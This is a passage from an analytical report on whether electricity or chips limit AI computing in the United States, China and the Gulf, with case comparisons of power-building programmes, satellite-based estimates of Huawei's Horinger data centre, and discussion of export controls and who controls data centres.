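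Private companies then built the turbines at their own risk. Texas had about 12 GW of wind capacity when the lines opened and about 25 GW five years later. Operators had to discard about 17 per cent of potential wind output in 2009, but less than 1 per cent by 2014. Federal tax credits and cheaper turbines also encouraged wind farms, so the lines account for only part of this growth.

Electricity users bore the risk that the wind farms would not be built. Littlechild and Baldick cite an estimate that the lines brought wholesale market benefits of about $170 million a year counting only the wind farms that existed beforehand, and up to about $330 million including newer ones. At the higher figure, users would need 21 years to recover $7 billion, before interest. A summary of the same research gives a payback period of about 14 years, presumably because it counts other benefits such as cleaner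 air.

Critics focus on customers' bills. Bennett and Piracci (2026), writing for the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, found that the average customer on the main Texas grid paid 57 per cent more for transmission in 2024 than in 2010, after adjusting for inflation and growth in demand. They attribute 28 per cent of transmission charges since 2013 to wind and solar, including the zones, so most of the charges had other causes. People living near the new lines also bore costs of up to $241 million, mostly without compensation.

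The Texas programme resembles China's in that grid companies built first and all users paid, but in Texas an elected legislature set the goal and landowners could contest each route. Texas is now applying this approach to large consumers of power. In September 2024 the commission adopted a plan for lines into the Permian Basin, where oil and gas companies are switching their equipment to electricity. Newcomers will play a smaller part this time, because a 2019 law restricts who may build lines that connect to an existing utility's equipment.

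### Government-built and privately built power compared

The table compares these three cases with the four in which governments built power or directed its use. Costs are in the money of the time, except France's.

| Case and main builders of the power | Time to power | Scale | Cost | Waste | Who owned the resulting industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest aluminium (federal government) | Two years for the wartime smelters, with the first dam already running | 1.3 GW of dams by 1944 | $250 million for the dams | Government sold smelters at a loss after the war | Alcoa, then also Reynolds and Kaiser |
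| Uranium enrichment (TVA and private utilities) | Two to three years | About 5 GW | About $150 to $185 per kilowatt | Little, since the power plants outlasted the enrichment plants | Federal government |
| French nuclear power (state utility) | About six years for the first reactors ordered in 1974 | 53 GW by 1990 | About €1,300 per kilowatt in 2010 prices | Too much capacity for French demand, partly exported | Largely state-owned firms, some later sold abroad |
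| Chinese aluminium (private and state firms) | Steady building since 2000 | About 63 GW of added demand | No reliable total | Overcapacity and forced closures | Private groups and state companies |
| Niagara Falls (private investors) | Five years | 0.08 GW by 1904 | Several million dollars | Little at first, heavy pollution later | Private manufacturers, including Alcoa |
| Gas-plant boom (mostly independent companies) | Two to three years per plant | Over 250 GW, 1999 to 2006 | Over $240 billion | Idle plants and bankruptcies | No new industry; creditors, utilities and rivals took over many plants |
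| Texas wind (private turbines, state-planned lines) | Eight and a half years from law to finished lines | Lines for 18.5 GW | Over $7 billion for the lines | Lines cost over 40 per cent more than planned | Private wind companies |

Ownership does not explain how long projects took to deliver power, since gas developers took about as long as the TVA and the private utilities that supplied the enrichment plants. The quick projects had a guaranteed buyer, simple plants or both. The gas boom compares well in scale even with France's nuclear programme, the most determined government effort of the four. France built roughly 0.9 kilowatts of nuclear capacity per person in 16 years. The United States added about as much gas capacity per person in eight, but the French reactors ran far more of the time.

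Seven cases cannot show whether governments or private investors generally build faster. Historians write much more about dams that attracted smelters and booms that ended in spectacular bankruptcies than about public power that no factory wanted or industrial parks that stayed empty, so a list like this one exaggerates how often power brings industry. Most of the cases also mix public and private decisions, and each had its own advantage, such as a war or a surplus of gas. With so few cases, it is impossible to separate the effect of ownership from that of those advantages. Hill's comparison of states is better evidence because it covers many places over the same years, but it covers only the narrower question of whether open markets led to more building.

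The gas boom shows that private investors can add power on the scale AI now needs, and the Texas zones show that a democracy can build lines before the customers arrive. Neither case shows that this could happen as quickly today.

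## Whether electricity or chips holds back each country now

Extra electricity increases AI computing only where there are unused chips to run on it. In late 2026, China has spare electricity but too few chips, while some American companies own chips they cannot yet power.

### What the national totals leave out

Everlyn and colleagues count 56 GW of data-centre capacity in the United States and a little over 24 GW in China, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. Their Chinese figure excludes roughly 20 GW of projects with a delivery date and another 30 GW that companies have only announced. If all of these projects went ahead, China would have about 74 GW. The Taiwanese technology publisher DIGITIMES forecasts that the United States will have 118 GW by 2030 and keep a substantial lead (*In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast*, 2026).

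These totals cover buildings and their power supply. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, the database behind the 56 GW, tracks the IT power of sites that host email and online shops as well as AI. Epoch AI has identified 99 large AI sites, most of them American, with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power.

The gap is wider when measured in chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated in 2026 that Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If American companies had all the rest, they would have six times as much compute as Chinese companies. The true ratio is lower, because other countries own some of those chips, but it is probably well above 2.3.

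Of the 2.8 million, about 900,000 came from Chinese-made chips, 460,000 from legal imports and 450,000 from smuggled chips. Chinese companies rent the remaining million or so in foreign data centres. The 1.8 million inside China would need roughly 4 GW of IT power at the efficiency of Huawei's chips, about a sixth of the country's data-centre capacity. Many of the other data centres cannot cool AI servers, but China has far more powered space than its AI chips need.

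Chinese companies have abundant electricity at home but still go abroad for computing, which suggests that chips are what hold them back. American rules let them rent advanced chips that they are not allowed to own. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports a forecast that this remote access will reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

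### Counting chips from space

The best evidence on a single Chinese site comes from *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which used high-resolution satellite images to count the cooling units on and around each building. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units indicate how much IT power a building can support.

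The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the north zone had few cooling towers. Modern AI servers use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, and so need more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that the north zone probably held no powerful AI chips and left it out. The other two zones had four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW.

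Spinning cooling-tower fans and other signs in the images indicated that three of the four were running. Cottier and Bye expected the fourth to start by December.

Epoch AI's directory gives a lower figure of 170 MW for the three running buildings. The main reason seems to be that only 76 per cent of the district's racks are occupied. Applying that share to all four buildings gives about 217 MW, close to the 216 MW the directory projects once the fourth opens.

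To estimate the campus's computing capacity from its power, Cottier and Bye assumed that each building held the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, so the campus has roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The interval is wide because nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips. The estimate is at least plausible, since it would mean Horinger received about 11 per cent of all 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026.

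Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. An Epoch AI table from earlier in the year listed Alibaba's Zhangbei campus at about 130,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger may not be China's largest site.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Cottier and Bye compared Horinger with Colossus 2, the second campus xAI built in Memphis, which now belongs to SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives the American figures.

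| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 13.7 |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 476 | 1,175 | 2.5 |

Horinger therefore has about 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2. The ratio of compute is the product of the other two:

5.6 (power) × 2.5 (compute per megawatt) ≈ 14

If Horinger used Nvidia's chips with the same 170 MW, it would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of Colossus 2. If it kept its present chips but had 946 MW, it would have about 450,000, so the difference in power matters more than the difference in efficiency.

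A bigger campus would also need more chips, so this does not necessarily mean that China is short of power. Filling 946 MW would take about 630,000 of Huawei's chips, more than two-thirds of the 907,000 910Cs the company had sold to all its customers by the end of March 2026.

The figure of 2.5 is less certain than it looks because Epoch AI estimated Horinger's power and compute partly from the chips' published efficiency, so the ratio mostly restates the specifications. It does agree with a SemiAnalysis comparison, cited by Mainenti (2026) in *O grande centro de IA da Huawei visto por satélite*, in which Nvidia's systems were also about 2.5 times as efficient. The fourteenfold gap is even less certain. Horinger's interval alone would allow anything from 8 to 31, though no value in that range makes the two sites comparable. Epoch AI also warns in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity,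 2026* (2026) that its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth only about 80 per cent of the time.

The gap has also grown. Epoch AI's latest table lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, about 18 times as many as Horinger. In August 2024 the world's largest AI site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what Horinger had two years later. The largest site's total has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

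Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028, and Mainenti reports that Huawei's Wuhu campus should have about 151,000 by December 2027. Meta's Hyperion campus in the United States is due to reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028. If all three keep to schedule, Hyperion will have about 25 times as many as either of the others.

### Why Huawei makes so little compute

A longer Epoch AI report on Huawei estimates that in 2026 the company will make 1.5 million AI chips and Nvidia 5.9 million. In H100-equivalents, which adjust for each chip's performance, Huawei would make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had forecast about 4 per cent for 2026 on assumptions chosen to favour Huawei. McGuire supports export controls,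 but this forecast is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

American export controls limit the performance of each chip China makes by keeping the country from buying the machines that print the smallest transistors. As a result, SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for TSMC's process for Nvidia's next generation. Huawei can make its chips larger, but larger chips are more likely to contain a defect.

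Huawei's main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has two processors of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C, whose processors came largely from TSMC. The 950 has half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The next building at the Horinger campus should hold 950s. Epoch AI's projection implies that it will add 37,000 H100-equivalents for 135 MW, or about 270 per megawatt, compared with 476 at the campus now. The comparison uses 8-bit arithmetic, which puts the 950 at a disadvantage because the chip does relatively better on less precise calculations.

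Memory limits how many chips Huawei can finish. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data very quickly. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026, while CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only starting to produce HBM in quantity.

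Epoch AI's breakdown of the 1.5 million chips shows how Huawei is coping:

- 750,000 use slower ordinary memory, which suits the stage when a model reads a user's request but not the stage when it writes the answer
- 430,000 use what is left of the foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM
- 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM

Demand in China already exceeds this output. Shilov (2026) reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

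### Projections to 2028 and 2030

To see what China could sustain without foreign memory, Epoch AI also modelled Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM. It divided the gap with Nvidia into the amount of usable memory each company can get and the amount of compute each fits to a gigabyte of it:

2026: 73 (memory) × 2.7 (compute per gigabyte) ≈ 200

2028: 11 (memory) × 9 (compute per gigabyte) ≈ 100

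Chinese memory makers close much of the memory gap in two years. But Nvidia's chips improve so quickly over the same period that Huawei still makes only about 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2028, or around 1 million H100-equivalents. By then, weak processors hold Huawei back almost as much as scarce memory does.

Smuggled HBM would help Huawei, but not enough to close the gap with Nvidia. If Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM in 2028 as China could supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still make only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. In a very optimistic case for 2030, Epoch AI assumed that China's output of HBM wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, would grow eighteenfold. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at most 18 per cent of what Nvidia may make in 2028.

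Huawei is trying to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its new systems link 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Distant chips in such a large system share slower connections, so the benefit depends on software that places related work on nearby chips. Huawei's software is still immature. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, could not complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers present, and went back to Nvidia.

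These forecasts depend on plans that change. Somala and Bye (2026) note in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's accelerated September plan aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations of chips, while the plan used in Epoch AI's longer report implied a fourfold one. They still expect Huawei to be about four years behind Nvidia in 2030. Huawei also plans to stack processors vertically, which would pack in more transistors without better chip-printing machines, but its first AI chip made that way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors in 2028.

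### How far electricity can make up for chips

China's cheap power offsets some of the inefficiency of Huawei's chips. The chips use about 2.5 times as much electricity for the same work. At the price that China Daily reported, roughly a third of the American one, the electricity bill for that work would still be slightly lower than in the United States.

Cheap power cannot make up for a shortage of chips. By Epoch AI's figures, each Huawei chip at Horinger needs 1.5 to 1.8 kW of IT power. At that rate, running all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would take less than 3 GW, or about 3.5 GW with cooling. China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, and although much of it was solar and wind, a tiny share could supply every chip Huawei makes in a year.

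Running the chips Nvidia produces takes much more power. At Colossus 2's power per chip, 5.9 million chips would draw about 12 GW of IT power. At its power per unit of compute, 23 million H100-equivalents would draw about 20 GW. Most of that demand is in the United States, where customers already wait years for a grid connection. The American power shortage is therefore partly a result of having so many chips.

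A shortage of chips alone does not easily explain why China uses so little of the chip capacity it has. Caixin Global's *The endgame of computing power is electricity* (2025) put the average use of AI chips in Chinese data centres below 30 per cent, and reported that fewer than 5 per cent of centres did much training. The most likely explanation is that many of the chips were weak models scattered among small centres, which cannot be combined to train a large model. If so, better placement and software would give China more usable compute without new chips, and more electricity would still not help.

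### American chips waiting for power

Amazon is the clearest American case of electricity holding back compute. Sunil (2026), in *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses*, reported in October that the company was storing $5 billion of servers because its data centres lacked power. If servers make up three-quarters of the cost of a site like Colossus 2, $5 billion would buy about 200,000 H100-equivalents, so Amazon's warehouses may have held more than twice as much compute as Huawei's Horinger campus.

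The story is limited evidence. According to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), Amazon allegedly receives billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month, so $5 billion could be only a month or two of deliveries. Some sites were also not ready for the racks, which suggests slow construction as well as a lack of electricity.

xAI's difficulty shows up in court. Civil rights and environmental groups sued over the gas turbines that power its campuses from Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi, and asked in May 2026 for an emergency order to shut them down. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 turbines in satellite images that month and reports xAI's reply that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. xAI had every reason to say so, but the number of turbines suggests that the grid could not have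 replaced them quickly.

As at its first Memphis site, xAI did not wait for grid power at Colossus 2. Work there began in February 2025, and the site had 239 MW running by October and 946 MW by June 2026. Huawei took twenty months to get its first 42 MW running at Horinger, although China has plenty of power.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September that the company tracks "every single gigawatt of land, power and shell" in the world, according to The Information's *How Nvidia Is Trying to Solve the Data Center Power Bottleneck*. A shell is a finished building without servers. The tracking suggests that Nvidia's chip sales depend partly on whether customers have sites and power for the chips.

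Some claims about American delays are probably exaggerated. SemiAnalysis rejects the common claim that half of the data centres planned for 2026 are late, and blames forecasters who take every announcement at face value. Over six months, its own forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1 per cent for sites that the big technology companies build themselves, and by less than 5 per cent for rented ones. This is good evidence that serious projects are mostly on schedule, but weaker evidence that power is plentiful, because developers set those schedules knowing how long they would wait for electricity.

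Chips may also be close to limiting the United States. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is reducing the memory in next year's flagship chip because high-bandwidth memory is scarce and expensive. Companies probably differ in whether they lack chips or power, but for the largest American developers, power and finished buildings seem to be the tighter limit at present.

### How the limits could switch

Tian and Wen report that Elon Musk has predicted China will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because it adds electricity so much faster. To do that, China would have to import or make many more chips.

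Imports could sharply increase China's compute within a year. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The H200 performs about as many calculations per second as the H100 but has more memory. McGuire estimated that importing 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. With 750,000 of these chips each, four Chinese companies could have built sites three times as powerful as the largest then running.

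At the 1.3 kilowatts per chip that Newkirk and colleagues assumed, 3 million H200s would need about 4 GW of IT power, which China as a whole could easily supply. But a single site with 750,000 of them would need nearly 1 GW, and in areas such as northern Hebei another substation can take years. With that many chips, electricity would start to matter in China, first as an advantage over the United States and later as a limit in crowded areas.

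The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, calculated that unrestricted sales of H200 chips to China would cut the American lead in compute to between 1.2 and 6.7 times China's, depending largely on how many chips China bought. ChinaTalk left the H200 out of its count because the orders were unconfirmed and regulators had not reached a decision.

The effect of chip sales to China on the United States depends on what limits American compute. If American companies cannot power more chips, selling some to China takes little compute away from them, although it still strengthens a rival. If memory is the limit, each H200 for China uses HBM that could have gone into a newer chip for an American customer, as IFP points out.

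Better Chinese chips would shift the constraint from chips to electricity more slowly. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei's 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents would need 25 to 38 GW of IT power at Horinger's present efficiency, more than all the data-centre capacity China has now. But Chinese planners expect computing centres to use 800 TWh in 2030, an average of about 91 GW, so even in this case the chips would probably not exhaust the electricity supply.

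The limit on the United States could change too. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. If real workloads gained even half of that, a company could more than double its compute by replacing the chips at an existing site, with no new grid connection. Huawei would also fall further behind in compute per megawatt.

### Signs of a change

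Several published figures would show such a shift.

| Indicator | Latest figure | Sign of a change |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT's wafers for HBM | 30,000 a month expected at the end of 2026 | Output well above the 100,000 forecast for 2028 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt at new Chinese sites | 476 at Horinger, about 270 projected for its next building | A new site near 1,000 |
| Chinese compute rented abroad | About 1 million H100-equivalents | A fall instead of the forecast rise |
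| Huawei's AI chip exports | On hold since September 2026 | Large foreign sales |
| American servers in storage | About $5 billion at Amazon | A shrinking stock while demand stays high |

China's use of rented compute is the hardest of these to interpret, because the US government could reduce it by restricting remote access even if China were still very short of chips. A shrinking American stock of unused chips would also be ambiguous, since it could mean that more power had become available or that chips had become scarcer.

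HBM production is the earliest indicator of China's domestic chip supply. Epoch AI assumes that a memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished Ascend chip, and that a sold chip takes another four to start running in a data centre, so a jump in CXMT's output would appear about nine months before the extra compute. An H200 shipment would give less notice, because the chips are already finished and much of the powered data-centre space to run them exists.

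## Whether supplying the power gives control of the computing

China and the Gulf monarchies can offer data centres plenty of electricity from largely state-directed power systems. This gives them control of the computing only if an electricity supplier can decide who uses the chips and for what, or can at least stop the chips from running. Other parties can do these things too, often more precisely.

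### Four roles in a data centre

Four parties have some hold over any data centre:

- The owner of the chips decides who may use them, and can move or sell them.
- The operator runs the site or the cloud service on it, knows the customers, and can close one customer's account while the others carry on.
- The government of the territory can pass laws about the site, inspect it and seize equipment.
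- The power supplier can refuse electricity or cut it off, usually for the whole site at once.

The operator has the most precise control over the computing. Collins and Bronk (2025) write in *AI Geoeconomics*, a paper from Rice University's Baker Institute, that Amazon's cloud business shut down the accounts of the Israeli spyware company NSO in 2021, after Amnesty International traced spying operations to those accounts. An electricity company could not have cut off NSO alone in a building full of other customers. Backup generators can also keep a site running through a power cut, as they did for basic cloud services when the Spanish and Portuguese grids failed for about 12 hours in April 2025.

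A government can also reach data centres abroad through companies based at home. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by investment value, and 56 per cent by value among projects that reportedly involved AI. Chinese companies operated 5 per cent by value, probably an underestimate because China discloses little. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the value, so all these shares are rough. They also warn that a legal claim over a site gives a government control only if it can enforce the claim or the company cooperates.

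The chip maker has none of the four roles, but it and the government that licenses its exports both influence who can become an owner. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a University of Oxford study that found AI computing is located in a few regions, belongs to a handful of cloud companies and runs almost entirely on one company's chips.

### Who holds the roles in the United States and China

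Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The companies that develop the most capable models often own much less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these central estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | Who owned most of it |
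|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | SpaceXAI |

The five companies used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 per cent of the roughly 16 million then running worldwide. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for almost half of that use but owned very little of the hardware.

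In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent data centre capacity from a competitor, xAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the deal covers all of xAI's first Memphis data centre and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year. The Tennessee Valley Authority's board had voted to supply xAI with grid power there, but xAI decided who would rent the data centres.

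In China, Everlyn and colleagues found that state-owned telecom carriers own a third of national data-centre capacity, or about 8 GW. ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, occupies about a fifth, or nearly 5 GW, and rents almost all of it. These figures measure buildings and their power supply, while the American ones measure chips. Large tenants usually install their own servers, so ByteDance probably owns most of the chips in the buildings it rents.

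| Role | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the chips | Mostly five large companies | Probably mostly technology companies and state carriers |
| Operating the site | Cloud companies, specialist landlords and some AI developers | State carriers, private landlords and technology companies |
| Governing the territory | Federal, state and local governments, subject to the courts | Central government and the provinces |
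| Supplying the power | Utilities, independent generators and some AI companies | State grid companies, with state and private generators |

State carriers held most of the Chinese data-centre market in the 2010s. Their share later fell to a third although state companies still ran the grid, so control of the grid did not keep the data centres in state hands. But the Chinese government hardly needs the grid to make companies obey, because a 2017 intelligence law obliges them to help state agencies on demand and the courts put few limits on the government. The Chinese case therefore cannot show how much control the power supply would give a state without those other means.

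### Chinese companies that rent abroad

Chinese companies rent computing abroad despite cheap power at home. Everlyn and colleagues expect the data-centre capacity that large Chinese companies lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, to about 4 GW. That figure excludes hundreds of thousands of chips that the companies rent from Western clouds. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance got access to the chips in Norway through the British company Nscale, and supplied 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

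Some of this computing serves users outside China, who would need data centres near them anyway. American chip rules explain much of the rest. Guidance published in May by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the American export-control agency, requires a licence for advanced chips going to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is located. A Chinese company could still rent chips that someone else owned.

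In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted renting chips too. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide a lot of remote computing to companies based in China. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

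A site with 760 H100s draws only about 1 megawatt, too little to stand out in electricity records, but the chip rule covers it.

The effects came quickly. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese alternatives (*Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs*, 2026). Nvidia told partners in South-East Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global (*SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, 2026).

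Malaysia had sites and power ready for this demand. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that the country's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 GW. Much of that is probably unbuilt, since Everlyn and colleagues count only about 15 GW in all of Asia-Pacific outside China. An anonymous former project manager said that operators may have reserved large amounts of electricity and set aside half for Chinese clients, and thought that up to half of the future capacity companies have signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen". This is one person's guess, but it illustrates well that reserved power is worth little without chips the customer is allowed to use.

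When the United States blacklisted the Singapore company Megaspeed and six related firms in November, Malaysia's trade ministry had data centres told not to host or serve them. Malaysia was following an American decision about chips, even though the data centres were on its own territory.

Chinese companies also own power plants in the region. Collins and Bronk identified 147 with Chinese owners or part-owners, with a combined capacity of about 34 GW. Nearly half of that capacity is in Indonesia and about 4 GW is in Malaysia, though none is in Johor, Malaysia's main data-centre hub. Collins and Bronk fear that Beijing could use such plants for spying or coercion, and want the United States and its allies to finance data centres and power plants abroad together. The owner of a plant on a shared grid could endanger the whole grid but cannot choose which data centre loses power. Chinese ownership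 of the plants also did not protect Chinese tenants from the November rule.

American control also has limits. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) found that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. American officials can punish whoever supplied the chips, but they cannot inspect the site or switch it off, as Chinese officials could.

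### Gulf power and American licences

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have ample energy and money, and state-owned companies that can build quickly, but they do not make advanced chips. Collins and Bronk describe how both countries at first divided their business between Chinese and American suppliers. The Emirati AI company G42 was reportedly developing its applications on a Huawei cloud in 2021, and Saudi Arabia licensed Huawei to store even top-secret government data.

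Saudi Arabia and the UAE later moved towards American companies for their most advanced computing. Google agreed on a $10 billion partnership with Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a 1 GW site in Abu Dhabi with G42, Oracle, Nvidia and others. Better American products probably explain part of the change, but the US government also applied pressure. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment around the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

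The United States has required licences for advanced chips sent to the Gulf since 2023. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server, G42's 35,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts, or 7 per cent of the planned site in Abu Dhabi. American companies working in the Emirates have obtained separate licences, so the site does not depend on G42's share alone. But even if the Emirates supplied all the power, they would still need permission from Washington for nearly every chip.

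Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule restored licence requirements for three groups of countries, one of which includes Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. Collins and Bronk write that the Biden administration's earlier AI Diffusion Rule, which never took effect, aimed partly to stop rival training centres from appearing where energy and capital were plentiful but controls were weak.

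The history of oil suggests that host countries could take control from the companies. For decades a few Western companies controlled most of the world's oil, until producing countries took over their fields in the 1970s. Collins and Bronk argue that American cloud companies would be harder to expel, because they control the chips as well as the buildings. They say this could change if China develops competitive chips, or if it conquers Taiwan and cuts off American access to TSMC's factories.

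Chip depreciation strengthens their argument. An oil field can produce for decades after a government seizes it, but a seized data centre would fall behind within a few years unless the new owner could buy replacement chips. A Gulf government could still hold a site briefly, and that might matter if the chips were running a very capable model.

The Gulf's power supply gave it some bargaining strength, because a country without spare electricity could hardly have attracted a 1 GW site. Brookings (2026) lists energy among many possible chokepoints in AI, along with minerals, chips, networks and talent. It recommends that countries manage their dependence through alliances, since they cannot control every layer. The Gulf states seem to have done this by offering energy and money and accepting American conditions on the chips.

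### When AI companies own the power plant

A developer that generates its own electricity also takes the supplier's role. SpaceXAI owns the chips at its second Memphis campus, operates the site and relies on its own gas turbines. It therefore holds three of the four roles there, and governments are the only outside check.

Those governments then lose regulatory oversight and survey data, as well as the connection requests that could reveal where a site is. No utility has to justify at a public hearing the cost of serving the site. State utility commissions oversee companies that sell electricity to the public, and a company that generates only for itself usually falls outside their authority. The federal energy statistics office surveys only grid-connected plants of one megawatt or more. A 2025 West Virginia law also stops counties and towns from using their own rules to limit certain data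 centres and the private power networks that serve them.

Air-quality law still applies. The lawsuit over SpaceXAI's turbines in Mississippi shows that a court can examine them, and campaigners could count them on satellite images. That law lets the public ask what the turbines emit, but it gives them no right to know what computing the chips are used for.

Gas plants also depend on an outside supplier, since their fuel usually comes by pipeline, and FERC regulates interstate pipelines. Only a site that runs on its own solar panels and batteries is almost completely independent of energy suppliers. Many developers plan to connect to the grid later, as at Abilene, which would put them back under regulators' oversight. The loss of oversight matters much less if AI rules apply to the operator or chip owner instead of depending on a grid connection.

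### If chips became plentiful

Chinese firms and Gulf states have depended on American decisions while advanced chips were scarce or restricted. If chips became plentiful, a site with power would be harder to find than the hardware to fill it. Power suppliers could then ask for more, because whoever supplies the scarcer of two necessary inputs can usually claim more of the profit.

How much more depends on the buyer's alternatives. Off-grid solar power in West Texas costs about 27 cents per kilowatt-hour in the model by Newkirk and colleagues, while grid power in East Texas costs industrial users less than 6. A supplier that charged more than 27 cents would give a developer reason to build its own plant. For a 1 GW site, the 21 cents between the two prices come to:

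8.76 billion kWh × $0.21 ≈ $1.8 billion a year

That is less than 8 per cent of the nearly $24 billion that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate such a site would earn. A supplier could demand much more from a developer that needs power immediately, because the solar plant takes two years to build. The supplier's bargaining strength shrinks as alternatives become available.

The United States is already a partial test, since power seems to be the tighter limit for its largest developers. Regulated utilities cannot take much advantage of this, because regulators set their prices and forbid them to discriminate between customers. Independent generators can bargain freely. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island for 20 years, at a price analysts estimated to be well above the market price. There is no public evidence that the reactor's owner, Constellation,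 gained any say over Microsoft's computing.

Even a company with scarce power may have to offer a stake in itself to get the credit it needs. TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner with a large grid connection in New York State, leased space to an AI cloud company in 2025. Google guaranteed part of the tenant's payments, which helped TeraWulf to borrow, and in return received rights to buy about 8 per cent of TeraWulf, later raised to 14 per cent.

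The strongest evidence for the bargaining argument is Anthropic's lease in Memphis. Epoch AI suggests Anthropic may be paying a large premium for a site that was already running. Any premium went to xAI, which owned the chips and operated the site, so it cannot show what electricity alone is worth.

Stronger evidence that power was becoming a source of control would include:

- power contracts that give the supplier a share of the computing, a veto over tenants or a right to inspect
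- a Gulf state that rejects American conditions and still gets enough advanced chips, perhaps from Huawei once it has some to export
- an AI company that changes how it trains or releases a model because a power supplier threatened to refuse it
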